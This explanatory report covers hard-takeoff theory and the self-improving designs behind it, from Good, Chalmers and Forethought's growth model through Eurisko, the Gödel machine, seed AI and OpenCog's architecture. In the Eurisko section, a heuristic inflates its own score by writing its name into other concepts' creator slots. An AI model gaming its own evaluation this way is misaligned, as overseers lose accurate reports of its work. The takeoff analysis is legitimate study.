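# Which AI Architectures Could Enable a Hard Takeoff, and Is OpenCog One of Them?

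## What a hard takeoff is and what an architecture has to do with it

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do, and superintelligence is an AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A hard takeoff takes less than about a year, and possibly only minutes. A soft takeoff takes many years, which gives society time to respond. Most accounts of a hard takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's improvements to itself also make it better at finding further improvements.

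Whether a hard takeoff could happen depends partly on chips, money and politics, and partly on the AI's internal design. Some researchers have thought that the usual kinds of AI would be poor at improving themselves, but that a different design could improve itself quickly. One candidate is OpenCog, an open-source system first released in 2008 and led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It connects several AI methods through one shared memory, in the hope that together they will produce general intelligence. Its successor, Hyperon, is a redesign from scratch.

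### Good's argument

Most later writers start from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
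4. Those machines would be better designers again, and would design machines better than themselves, and so on.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 to 3 follow almost entirely from definition and logic, and they produce only one better machine. They would hold even if that machine needed a century to design its successor. The explosion depends on step 4, which assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier to find, or at least that the designers improve as fast as the work gets harder.

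The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument premise by premise and named this assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called it the most crucial assumption in the argument and thought opponents would do best to attack it. The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if the returns shrink. Suppose that a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be more intelligent than its maker, but intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point, so self-improvement could continue forever without an explosion.

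However, Chalmers noted that the argument still works if the link between intelligence and design skill holds within just one type of system that people can build, over enough steps to reach superintelligence. He mentioned in passing that such a type could be a subset of architectures. The argument can therefore fail for most designs and succeed for one, which is why the choice of design is worth debating.

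### How fast counts as hard

The argument doesn't specify how fast AI would improve. Chalmers allowed "decades" for each of two steps, first from human-level AI to AI better than any human, then from there to superintelligence. He also thought "years" was a reasonable guess, and he knew of people who would say days.

Writers who do care about speed draw the lines in different places. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* calls a takeoff hard if it takes minutes, days or months, and soft if it takes years or decades. It is an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate took place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the later vocabulary, used three categories. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the book, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.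 A six-month takeoff would be hard by LessWrong's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

Goertzel used a much stricter definition of "hard". His essay *Semihard Takeoff* (2014) defines a hard takeoff as one that is over in five minutes or a similarly short time. He favoured a semi-hard takeoff, which would go from slightly below human level to massively above it in a few years. A critic who rejects the five-minute version has not thereby given a reason to reject one that lasts ten months. Goertzel added that even five years from toddler level to human level, and five more to superhuman level, would be a "FOOM" (slang for a hard takeoff) on the time scale of human history.

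Forecasts also differ in where they start measuring a takeoff. Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate 100%. The median result is three years. But *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the same work, also gives a best guess of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence, unless humanity chooses to go slower. The same forecast is therefore a takeoff of several years by the first measure and a hard takeoff by the second. The forecasting group AI Futures (2025) uses a third starting point, the full automation of coding.

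In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra objected that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are too vague to date anything by. Cotra proposed looking outside the AI companies instead, at fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and measuring how many years of progress at the old human pace they make in each calendar year once AI can do all the thinking in them. This is easier to observe, but it measures something later than the takeoff itself. In Cotra's fast scenario, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months while physical technology barely changes, and the new machines arrive only afterwards.

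### Reaching human level and going on from there

People arguing about a particular AI project often conflate whether that kind of system can reach human-level intelligence with how quickly it would go further if it did.

Chalmers made them separate premises and tied the second to how people build the system. He called a method extendible if its users can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. Ordinary programming is extendible, since almost every program can be improved, and so is machine learning, where one can refine the learning algorithm or train for longer. Biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers observed, better sex does not produce genius babies. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point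 a more accurate copy is no more intelligent.

A program well below human level might also be able to improve itself, and if it kept improving, it would pass through human level on the way to superintelligence. Chalmers granted this possibility but could find no clear case of it. His best example was humans, who may yet build something smarter than themselves.

OpenCog's years of slow progress towards human-level intelligence are evidence against it as a route to AGI, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if it got there. A good account of how the system could rewrite its own code would help answer that second question, but it gives no reason to expect OpenCog to reach human level.

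### What "architecture" covers

In machine learning, "architecture" often means only the layout of a neural network. In the takeoff debate, it means the plan of a whole system: how the system represents what it knows, which methods it learns by, what it stores and for how long, and how it decides what to do next, which is called control. A cognitive architecture is a fixed plan of this kind whose designers intend the parts to add up to a whole mind.

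Architectures can store the same fact, such as that cats are animals, in different ways. One system may store it as a labelled link between two entries in a graph, where another part of the program can find, inspect and change it. A neural network spreads the same fact across a great many numerical weights, and the usual way to change it is more training. The first kind of system looks much easier to improve from within, and for a long time many people thought it was. Alignment Forum's reference entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* still records the view that neural networks and large hand-coded projects would have a harder time improving themselves than a "seed AI", a system built for that purpose. That view assumes the AI improves itself by editing its own internals. But a neural network that can write software can instead improve the code that trains its successor without understanding its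 own weights.

Most candidates for a hard takeoff belong to one of four families. Proof-based self-rewriters replace part of their own code once they have proved that the replacement will serve their goal better. The standard example is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Integrative cognitive architectures, including OpenCog and Hyperon, combine several AI methods, such as logical reasoning and the evolution of small programs, around a shared memory. Language models with scaffolds combine a neural network trained to predict text with ordinary software, the scaffold, that gives the network tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Brain-like learning systems use the brain's principles of learning without copying any particular brain.

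Good leaned towards a design based on the brain. He thought the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and his 1965 paper sets out a theory of how assemblies of neurons hold memory and meaning. His argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't use that theory and, if it is sound, applies to any machine that can design machines.

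### A simple growth model

In Bostrom's model of takeoff speed, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). Both can rise during self-improvement, and whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on which rises faster.

The research organisation Forethought modelled the case where AI does all the AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The toy model starts with a single AGI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling requires six papers, two AGIs need three months to complete it. If the one after that requires 18 papers, four AGIs need four and a half months, so progress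 slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling requires only three papers, two AGIs finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers required keeps growing by half each time, every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, though in reality physical limits would stop the process.

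A single number, the returns parameter r, captures the difference. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To double the software once, then, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the effort that each new doubling demands grows by the same factor. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, because the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the one by the other gives the rule:

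time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r = 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and reaching superintelligence takes ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold. The last column of the table instead gives the longest the first doubling could take for all ten to fit into one year.

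| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Longest first doubling for ten in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | about 1,000 years | about 9 hours |
| 1 | the same | 120 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | about 40 months | 3.6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | about 32 months | 4.5 months |
| no diminishing returns | half as long | about 24 months | 6 months |

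An r of 2 produces an explosion, with each doubling faster than the last, but if the first doubling takes 12 months, the whole climb still takes more than three years, which is Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff. For the same climb to fit into a year, the first doubling has to take less than four months. Raising r further helps little. Even in the bottom row, which assumes that improvements never get any harder to find, the first doubling has to be done within about six months. Chalmers quotes an early argument of this form, made in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known proponent of hard takeoff. In that argument, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one, then after six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. An accelerating feedback loop therefore produces a hard takeoff only if it also starts fast.

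A fast start can also make up for poor returns, at least for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, r is only 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the first takes just a month. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress drops off.

All of this uses software efficiency as a stand-in for intelligence, but the two are different. In the toy model, the AGIs need less compute to run but don't become more intelligent, so ten doublings produce a thousand times as many researchers of the original quality. Chalmers did not count a mind that merely runs faster as more intelligent, and by the same reasoning a thousand copies would hardly count either. Forethought's more general version also covers improvements in ability, counting one as a doubling if it adds as much to the AI's cognitive output as doubling its efficiency would. This definition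 keeps the arithmetic simple but does not settle how many doublings separate a human-level AI from a superintelligence.

Ten doublings, a 1,000-fold gain, might leave an AI well short of superintelligence. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) equates a gain of 12 or 13 factors of ten in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) with about four jumps as large as the one from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to its successor, GPT-4. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gain produces roughly one such jump. The time that further doublings would add depends on r. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings beyond the first ten would add about five weeks at r = 2 and ten years at r = 1.

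The formula also assumes that each improvement takes effect at once. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model with current methods takes about three months, although changes made after the main training run can take much less. In the fastest case that r = 2 allows, ten doublings fit into a year and the tenth takes about five days. A system that needs three months of training for every improvement could not keep up with that schedule. It would have to shorten its training drastically or find gains that need no training, for instance in its scaffold. A design that could rewrite its own working parts while running would avoid this delay, provided that it could reach human level in the first place.

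## 1965 to 2007: Programs designed to rewrite themselves

Good's argument describes what a self-improving machine would do, but not how to build one. In 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). Over the next four decades, a few researchers tried to work out what that capacity would consist of, and one built a program that had some of it.

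### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, started with a program that couldn't change itself, the Automated Mathematician (AM) of 1976. It held 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding and judging new concepts. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function. AM used these rules to alter and combine concepts, and got from sets to whole numbers, arithmetic and primes. But Johnson (1984) reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10% after about 200 discoveries, and that AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even.

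Lenat had written AM's heuristics for sets, but AM was now working on numbers. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown traced AM's limit to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Adding some by hand helped slightly. The obvious next step was a program that found its own heuristics, and Lenat was already working on one, called Eurisko, in 1976.

This turned out to be much harder than he expected. AM had worked by making small changes to pieces of Lisp, a programming language. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept often gives another useful concept. Lisp has no such relation to heuristics, and small changes to a good heuristic almost always gave a useless one. So Lenat designed a new language in which a heuristic was a record with dozens of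 labelled slots for its conditions, its actions and facts about it, such as its worth. Small changes now usually produced rules that made sense. For example, AM had a heuristic to try a more general version of a concept if it had few examples. Changing the condition to "many examples" and the action to "try a more specialised version" gives another reasonable rule. A random change to the equivalent Lisp code would more likely produce a rule that crashed or did nothing.

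Eurisko's heuristics had the same format as its other concepts, so a heuristic could work on other heuristics or on itself. Lenat saw no need for a separate category of rules about rules, but Eurisko eventually defined one, mainly for what Lenat called aesthetic reasons. The program kept the distinction because running a rule on other rules usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts. Lenat estimated that testing a new rule took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge one rule. If that holds generally, improvements to a program's ability to improve take longer to confirm than ordinary improvements.

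Lenat stored even the program's main control loop in this editable form so that Eurisko could change it. Given some concepts about Lisp, Eurisko made parts of itself more efficient. But its changes to its control code "always resulted in bugs", which Lenat blamed on Eurisko's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players in the national tournament designed fleets on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated some 10,000 battles and adjusted the worth of each concept, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, to fit the results. It cut the worth of the energy gun from 500 to 100 after the simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to it. According to Johnson, most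 human players entered about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, with heavy armour and many small weapons. In its first battle, it lost 50 ships and destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20. The fleet won the 1981 championship, although Lenat had never played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a new Eurisko fleet won again.

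It is hard to say how much of the win was Eurisko's doing. Lenat credited 60% of it to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and he had no reason to understate the program's share. Eurisko ran overnight, and in the morning he read the results, encouraged promising conjectures and weeded out mistakes that would have wasted much of its running time. Traveller also suited the method because its rules were exact and a computer could simulate a battle in 2 to 30 minutes. Nobody had a comparable simulator for testing whether a change made a program more intelligent.

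Johnson also described a flaw in Eurisko's scoring. Each new concept had a slot naming the heuristic that had created it. During one run, Lenat noticed that the worth of a newly created heuristic kept rising. It was looking up the new concepts with the highest worth and writing its own name into their creator slots, without doing anything useful itself. Eurisko tended to prefer rules with higher worth, so without a person reading the results, this one could have gained more and more influence over what the program did. The rules under evaluation could edit the records used to evaluate them. Any program that can change everything about itself faces the same problem, because it can also change how it measures success.

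Eurisko did not take off, and winning at Traveller didn't make it better at programming. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, concluded from Lenat's work that the form of a discovery program's representations must closely match their meaning, so that a small change to one is a small change to the other. Lenat had provided most of that match in Eurisko himself. The program could add new kinds of slot, but the basic language and the starting concepts for each field came from him.

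### The Gödel machine

If a program's changes to itself are usually bad, one remedy is to allow only changes that it has proved to be good. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, specified a machine that works this way, and contrasted it with Lenat's "human-assisted, non-autonomous" learner. The Gödel machine takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how to write mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. It is a mathematical design, and Schmidhuber's paper reports no experiments with one. It works like this:

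1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the outside world, which can be any learning method, and a second program that searches for proofs. The two run side by side.
2. The proof searcher holds a set of axioms. They describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what each operation costs, what the designers know about the environment, and the machine's entire initial code, including the proof searcher. Putting a full description of a program inside that program sounds circular, but it is possible, because software can include a routine that prints the software.
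3. Another axiom states the goal as a utility function. A typical one is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life: u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)].
4. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs about them.
5. It looks for a proof of one particular statement, the target theorem: u(if the machine switches to the rewrite at time t) > u(if it does not switch at time t). The time t lies slightly in the future, to leave room for checking the result and making the switch.
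6. When the searcher has such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite. This may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may even replace the utility function, if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", given consistent axioms. The proof relies on the fact that a machine that doesn't switch continues to search and may find something better later. Suppose the searcher has a rewrite that would raise total reward by 10%, but running it would prevent a 50% improvement that the search would soon find. Then the expected reward from not switching includes the 50% improvement, so the target theorem is false and the machine can't prove it. The machine therefore never makes a change when, by its own axioms, it would do better to wait. The same reasoning covers later rewrites,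 because the expected reward from switching depends on everything the rewritten machine does afterward, including further rewrites.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A rewrite only has to be better than continuing the current search, so if that search is very slow, almost any improvement qualifies. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a rate of improvement, or that even one rewrite will happen. And higher utility need not mean higher intelligence. Schmidhuber gave the example of an environment where the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as quickly as possible, and so may delete its own proof searcher.

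### Why the proofs are hard to find

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, and some useful rewrites have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber wasn't worried by this limit because, he argued, humans can't do much without a proof either. But people often adopt unproven changes because they did well in tests.

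Even when a proof exists, the machine still has to find it. Schmidhuber's searcher tries small programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the running time equal to its probability. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of n instructions gets a probability of 1/K^n. The searcher doubles the time limit with each phase, so an n-instruction program that needs s steps to write its proof succeeds after roughly s × K^n steps in total.

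Suppose the language has ten instructions, and the shortest program that can write a suitable proof is 30 instructions long and runs for 1,000 steps. The search then takes about 10^33 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need more than 30 million years. And 30 instructions is very short for a program that has to reason about the machine's whole software and its future.

Schmidhuber described this search as having an optimal order of complexity, which is technically true. The factor K^n doesn't depend on the difficulty of the task, so the standard notation for how running time grows leaves it out. He said openly that such factors are typically far above 10^1000 for earlier methods of this type that cannot change their own search. His machine could in principle prove that a faster searcher is better and switch to it, but it has to find that first proof with its original,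 slow searcher.

The last difficulty is that the statement to be proved concerns all the reward the machine will receive for the rest of its life, in a world it only partly knows. Some cases are easy, because the proof only has to show which of two utilities is larger, without calculating either. The machine might quickly prove, for example, that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the time it takes to install the change. But ordinary optimising software already speeds up existing code. A better method of learning would matter far more for a takeoff, and whether one method learns better than another usually depends on what the world is like. Schmidhuber pointed out that the axioms can include probabilities, so the machine doesn't need certainty about the world. Somebody still has to write down enough true axioms about the world to prove which method is better, and AI researchers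 normally settle such questions by experiment.

Schmidhuber had already built self-modifying learners that relied on experience. Their "success-story algorithm" periodically checked whether past self-modifications had been followed by faster reward, and undid those that had not. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the earlier systems actually ran, and one solved a complex task. Yampolskiy called searching for provable improvements optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. Later projects named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 and the approximate version planned for Hyperon, don't require a strict proof for each change.

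### Seed AI

*Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a chapter in a book that Goertzel co-edited, defines a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Such an AI would require much more intelligence than Eurisko had, but much less than proof.

Most of the chapter is about how to get a working intelligence in the first place. Yudkowsky divided general intelligence into five levels, each resting on the one below: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He argued that self-improvement pays off only when a system already has some intelligence to apply to the job, and called it "not a cheap way to achieve AI". At first the human programmers would do nearly all the work, and the AI's own contribution would grow in stages:

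- The AI applies a fixed set of routines to its code until they find nothing more to improve.
- It searches for improvements. More computing power sometimes finds more of them, but each further gain costs exponentially more, and the kinds of improvement it can find are limited.
- It always has many small improvements in view, but only its programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds.
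- Its own improvements sometimes make it more intelligent, and so bring new kinds of improvement into view.

Eurisko probably belongs at the second stage. A hard takeoff would need an AI beyond the fourth stage, one that no longer depends on its programmers and can see enough improvements from each level to reach the next. Yudkowsky compared these levels to the rungs of a ladder.

Yudkowsky thought that past examples of accelerating progress were a poor guide to how fast a seed AI would improve. Human knowledge has grown exponentially while the brains that produce it have stayed about the same, but a seed AI would also improve its own intelligence. Its progress might therefore be slower than exponential at the start, when the AI is still weak, and faster than exponential later. He also wrote that nobody had any idea at what point self-improvement becomes open-ended, or how fast it would proceed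 after that. The chapter gives reasons why a takeoff could be fast but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

Part of the case concerns architecture. Humans have no sense organ for code, and Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI could perceive the structure of a program as directly as people perceive shapes, and so might outdo human programmers while its general intelligence was still below theirs. If so, some designs would be much better at improving themselves than other, equally intelligent designs. Yudkowsky did not build a system to test this.

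### Hall's doubts about a lone self-improver

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) replied to Vernor Vinge's and Bostrom's predictions of a sudden takeoff, but his objections also apply to seed AI. He began with the "bootstrap fallacy", sceptics' name for the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit. Every attempt to build one had stalled at a disappointingly low level. AM and Eurisko came closest, and Hall thought that genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, had reached the same limit.

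Hall also saw a gap in the logic. If humans can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI could build another equal to itself, but it doesn't follow that either could build something better. He used the term "universality" for the level of ability at which a system can improve itself without limit, and asked whether anything has reached it. Chimpanzees clearly haven't, and an individual person may fall just short, because any fast learner has built-in assumptions about what it will find, and people get stuck in theirs. But the scientific community contains people with many different assumptions, and Hall could find no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run.

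Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible but requires a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist. That would make a takeoff slower than many people imagined. In 2007 he estimated that a single human-level AI would need one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That forecast now looks wrong, since programming was one of the first skilled jobs that language models learned to do well.

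Hall made his economic argument later, at a conference in 2008 and then in an essay for the Foresight Institute, *Singularity, part 3* (2009). He argued that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improvements from everyone else than to improve itself alone. He estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to cognitive science, and assumed that together they improved AI as fast as Moore's law improved computer chips. Doubling every 18 months is a gain of about 59% a year, so each researcher contributes about 0.002% a year. An AI with the ability of one human researcher would improve itself at the same negligible rate. By this reasoning, it would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware each year.

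The AI also never reaches a point where it would do better working alone. It may get better at designing chips, but so do the chip companies, and they have the same new technology and many more designers. Hall said his conclusion would hold even if his numbers were far off. Even if 300 people could produce all that progress, one AI working full time would add only about 0.2% a year. To keep up with the rest of the field, it would have to do as much work as everyone else combined. Hall suspected that many stories of overnight takeoff rely on the assumption that the AI has such superhuman ability from the start.

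He then worked out what he regarded as an upper limit. All 30,000 researchers hand over their jobs and salaries to 30,000 equally able AIs. Hardware improves at the rate of Moore's law, and the AIs' software improves about as fast. After ten years the AIs do the work of about five billion people. Their output multiplies by about 3.3 each year, so a 1,000-fold gain takes nearly six years, which is too slow for a hard takeoff.

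This limit depends on a questionable assumption in the second half of Hall's argument, that improvements become harder to find at exactly the rate at which the research workforce grows. Progress is therefore no faster at the end of the decade than at the start, even though the workforce is about 170,000 times as large. In the first half, Hall let each researcher add a fixed amount of progress, so the larger workforce would make progress much faster. In terms of the simple growth model, his limit assumes r = 1, where every doubling takes as long as the last. With r above 1, growth would pass the limit.

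The trading argument is stronger, but it applies only to an AI that has to support itself and can buy the best technology on the open market. A company that owns a human-level AI can run thousands of copies as researchers and keep their discoveries to itself. Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Hall's essay and referred readers to his earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson on much the same issue.

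### Five requirements for a hard takeoff

None of these sources gives a complete list of what a self-improving design needs. The list below is this report's own, based on their arguments and Eurisko's failures.

1. The system can read and change its own design. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, adds that it needs a model of itself, so that it can reason about what a change would do. For a neural network, access to its successor's training code is enough.
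2. It can tell whether a change is an improvement. This is harder for a general intelligence than for a game player, because a change that helps with some tasks often hurts with others, and the measure has to be one that the system can't raise by cheating.
3. It is good at AI design. In Hall's calculation, one system or a group of copies has to match the output of a whole research field before it can outrun that field. Yampolskiy called it the fundamental open problem of the subject whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.
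4. Its gains do not shrink faster than its ability grows. Yampolskiy's example of failure is a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. The program gets faster at finding the same improvements but never learns to find new ones. In the growth model, meeting this requirement means that r is at least 1.
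5. Its tests and hardware are cheap and quick enough. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that it takes more than 10,000 games to confirm a 1% improvement in a chess program, or about a day on a home computer. Even that may be too few. If no games are drawn, a result of 5,050 wins to 4,950 would come up by luck about one time in six between equally good programs, and a reasonably safe verdict would need about 40,000 games.

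A stricter test usually takes longer, so a design that does very well on the second requirement may fail the fifth. The Gödel machine is the extreme case because its test can't wrongly approve a change as long as its axioms are true, but could take longer than the age of the universe. Eurisko's scores were quick to calculate but easy to cheat. An architecture can provide editable code, a sound test and some skill at design, but it has less influence over how hard the remaining improvements are to find or over the price of chips.

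## 1997 to 2020: How OpenCog worked and what it achieved

Lenat and Schmidhuber tried to design self-improvement directly. Goertzel planned to build a general intelligence first, and expected that people could later teach it enough computer science and mathematics to redesign itself. Most of OpenCog's design is therefore about ordinary thinking, such as remembering, reasoning, learning skills and choosing what to do.

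### From Webmind to OpenCog

In the early 1990s, Goertzel wrote programs in which many small parts were supposed to organise themselves into a mind by recognising patterns. They led to nothing practical. He recalls in Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), *OpenCog Hyperon*, that he wondered whether the programs were too small or the approach was fundamentally flawed. The size of the human brain suggested that scale might matter. Webmind, his project of the late 1990s, was meant to provide that scale by running large numbers of software agents over the internet, but the technology of the time couldn't support it.

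His next system was the Novamente Cognition Engine. Webmind's main loop had gone from agent to agent, and each agent carried out several functions. Novamente's main loop went from one thinking process to the next, and all the processes worked on the same store of knowledge, the Atomspace. Goertzel thought this arrangement ran more efficiently on ordinary computers, which keep memory and processing apart.

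In 2008, the company behind Novamente released large parts of the system as open-source software under the name OpenCog. The company and the Singularity Institute, the research organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded, provided the early funding. OpenCog was a general framework on which other researchers could build their own AI systems. CogPrime was Goertzel's own design for a complete mind to run on OpenCog. *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) summarises the design, and the two volumes of *Engineering General Intelligence* (including Part 2, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) describe it in more than 1,000 pages. In 2012, OpenCog contained only part of the design.

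### The Atomspace

The Atomspace is a network of nodes and links, which OpenCog's developers call Atoms. To record that cats eat mice, the system creates nodes for "cat", "mouse" and "eat" and a link that joins them in the right order. A link can connect more than two nodes, and it can point to another link. In one of Goertzel's examples, one link represents the statement that Ben Goertzel is incompetent, and a second link attaches that statement to the context "golf". An ordinary graph, in which every line joins two dots, needs extra nodes and special rules to represent this.

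Each Atom also has a numerical truth value and attention value. The truth value consists of a strength, which is roughly a probability, and a confidence, which reflects the amount of evidence. The attention value shows how important the Atom is now and is likely to be later.

Goertzel wanted the Atomspace to combine the strengths of logic and neural networks. The system would store a concept such as "cat" partly as a few explicit statements and partly as a large pattern of weak associations among other Atoms. If it lost the explicit statements, it could probably reconstruct them from the associations, though this would take some effort and might change them slightly.

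He also thought that a single method for every kind of knowledge would be far too slow on real computers. CogPrime therefore has six kinds of memory, each with its own methods:

| Memory | Main form of storage | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Atoms with truth values | Probabilistic logic networks (PLN) |
| Skills | Short programs | MOSES, or simpler trial and error |
| Events | Simulations and Atoms | A built-in world simulator |
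| Sights, sounds and movements | Layered neural networks | A separate deep-learning system |
| What deserves attention | Importance values and associations | Economic attention allocation (ECAN) |
| Goals | Atoms joined by logical links | PLN and ECAN |

### Reasoning with PLN

PLN is a set of rules for drawing uncertain conclusions from uncertain facts. Each rule has a formula for calculating the conclusion's truth value.

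Suppose a robot in a playroom knows that 90% of the things in a toy box are blocks and that 80% of blocks are wooden. Blocks make up 30% of all the objects in the room, and wooden objects make up 40%. How likely is it that something from the toy box is wooden? Let A stand for things in the box, B for blocks and C for wooden things. The standard deduction formula, from Goertzel (2024), *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, is:

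P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × (P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B))

The calculation has two parts:

1. Blocks make up 90% of the box, and 80% of blocks are wooden. Wooden blocks are therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the things in the box.
2. The other 10% of the box isn't blocks. Wooden blocks make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the objects in the room, so other wooden things make up 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. Non-blocks make up 0.70 of the room, so a non-block has a 0.16 / 0.70 = 0.23 chance of being wooden. This adds 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.02.

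The answer is about 0.74.

The formula assumes that blocks in the box are as likely to be wooden as blocks elsewhere, and that the same is true of non-blocks. If the teacher keeps the plastic blocks in the box, the answer could be far off. If the box holds less than about a fifteenth of the objects in the room, the four starting numbers are consistent with any answer from 0 to 1. Goertzel accepted that the assumption is crude, but pointed out that other probabilistic methods rely on similar ones. PLN also has another formula that makes a different assumption.

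Errors can build up when the system chains many deductions. Goertzel uses a simple approximation in which a conclusion's confidence is the product of its premises' confidences. Ten premises with a confidence of 0.9 each would then give a conclusion with a confidence of about 0.35.

A harder problem is deciding which deductions to make. PLN can answer a question by working backwards. It lists the combinations of rules and stored facts that might produce the answer, picks the promising ones, and looks for any missing facts they need. If each step offers 20 options, a ten-step argument has about ten trillion possible routes. In *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, the 2008 book on the method, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues wanted PLN to handle inferences with at least billions of premises, but described its practical use as "still at an early stage".

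### Learning skills with MOSES

For skills, CogPrime mainly relies on MOSES (Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search), which evolves short programs. It works roughly like this:

1. MOSES creates some candidate programs and rewrites each in a standard form, so that programs which do the same thing also look alike.
2. It scores each program by how well it does the task, with a penalty for length.
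3. It builds a statistical model of what the high-scoring programs have in common.
4. It uses the model to produce new candidates, and repeats the process.

The standard form addresses the problem Lenat had with Eurisko, where small changes to the code of a good heuristic usually made it useless. Goertzel found that without such a form, existing learning algorithms could not use tested programs to draw useful conclusions about untested ones. He wrote that MOSES was "dramatically more effective than genetic programming" on relevant kinds of problems. The overview gives no figures for this comparison, and adds that MOSES needed more testing on complex tasks.

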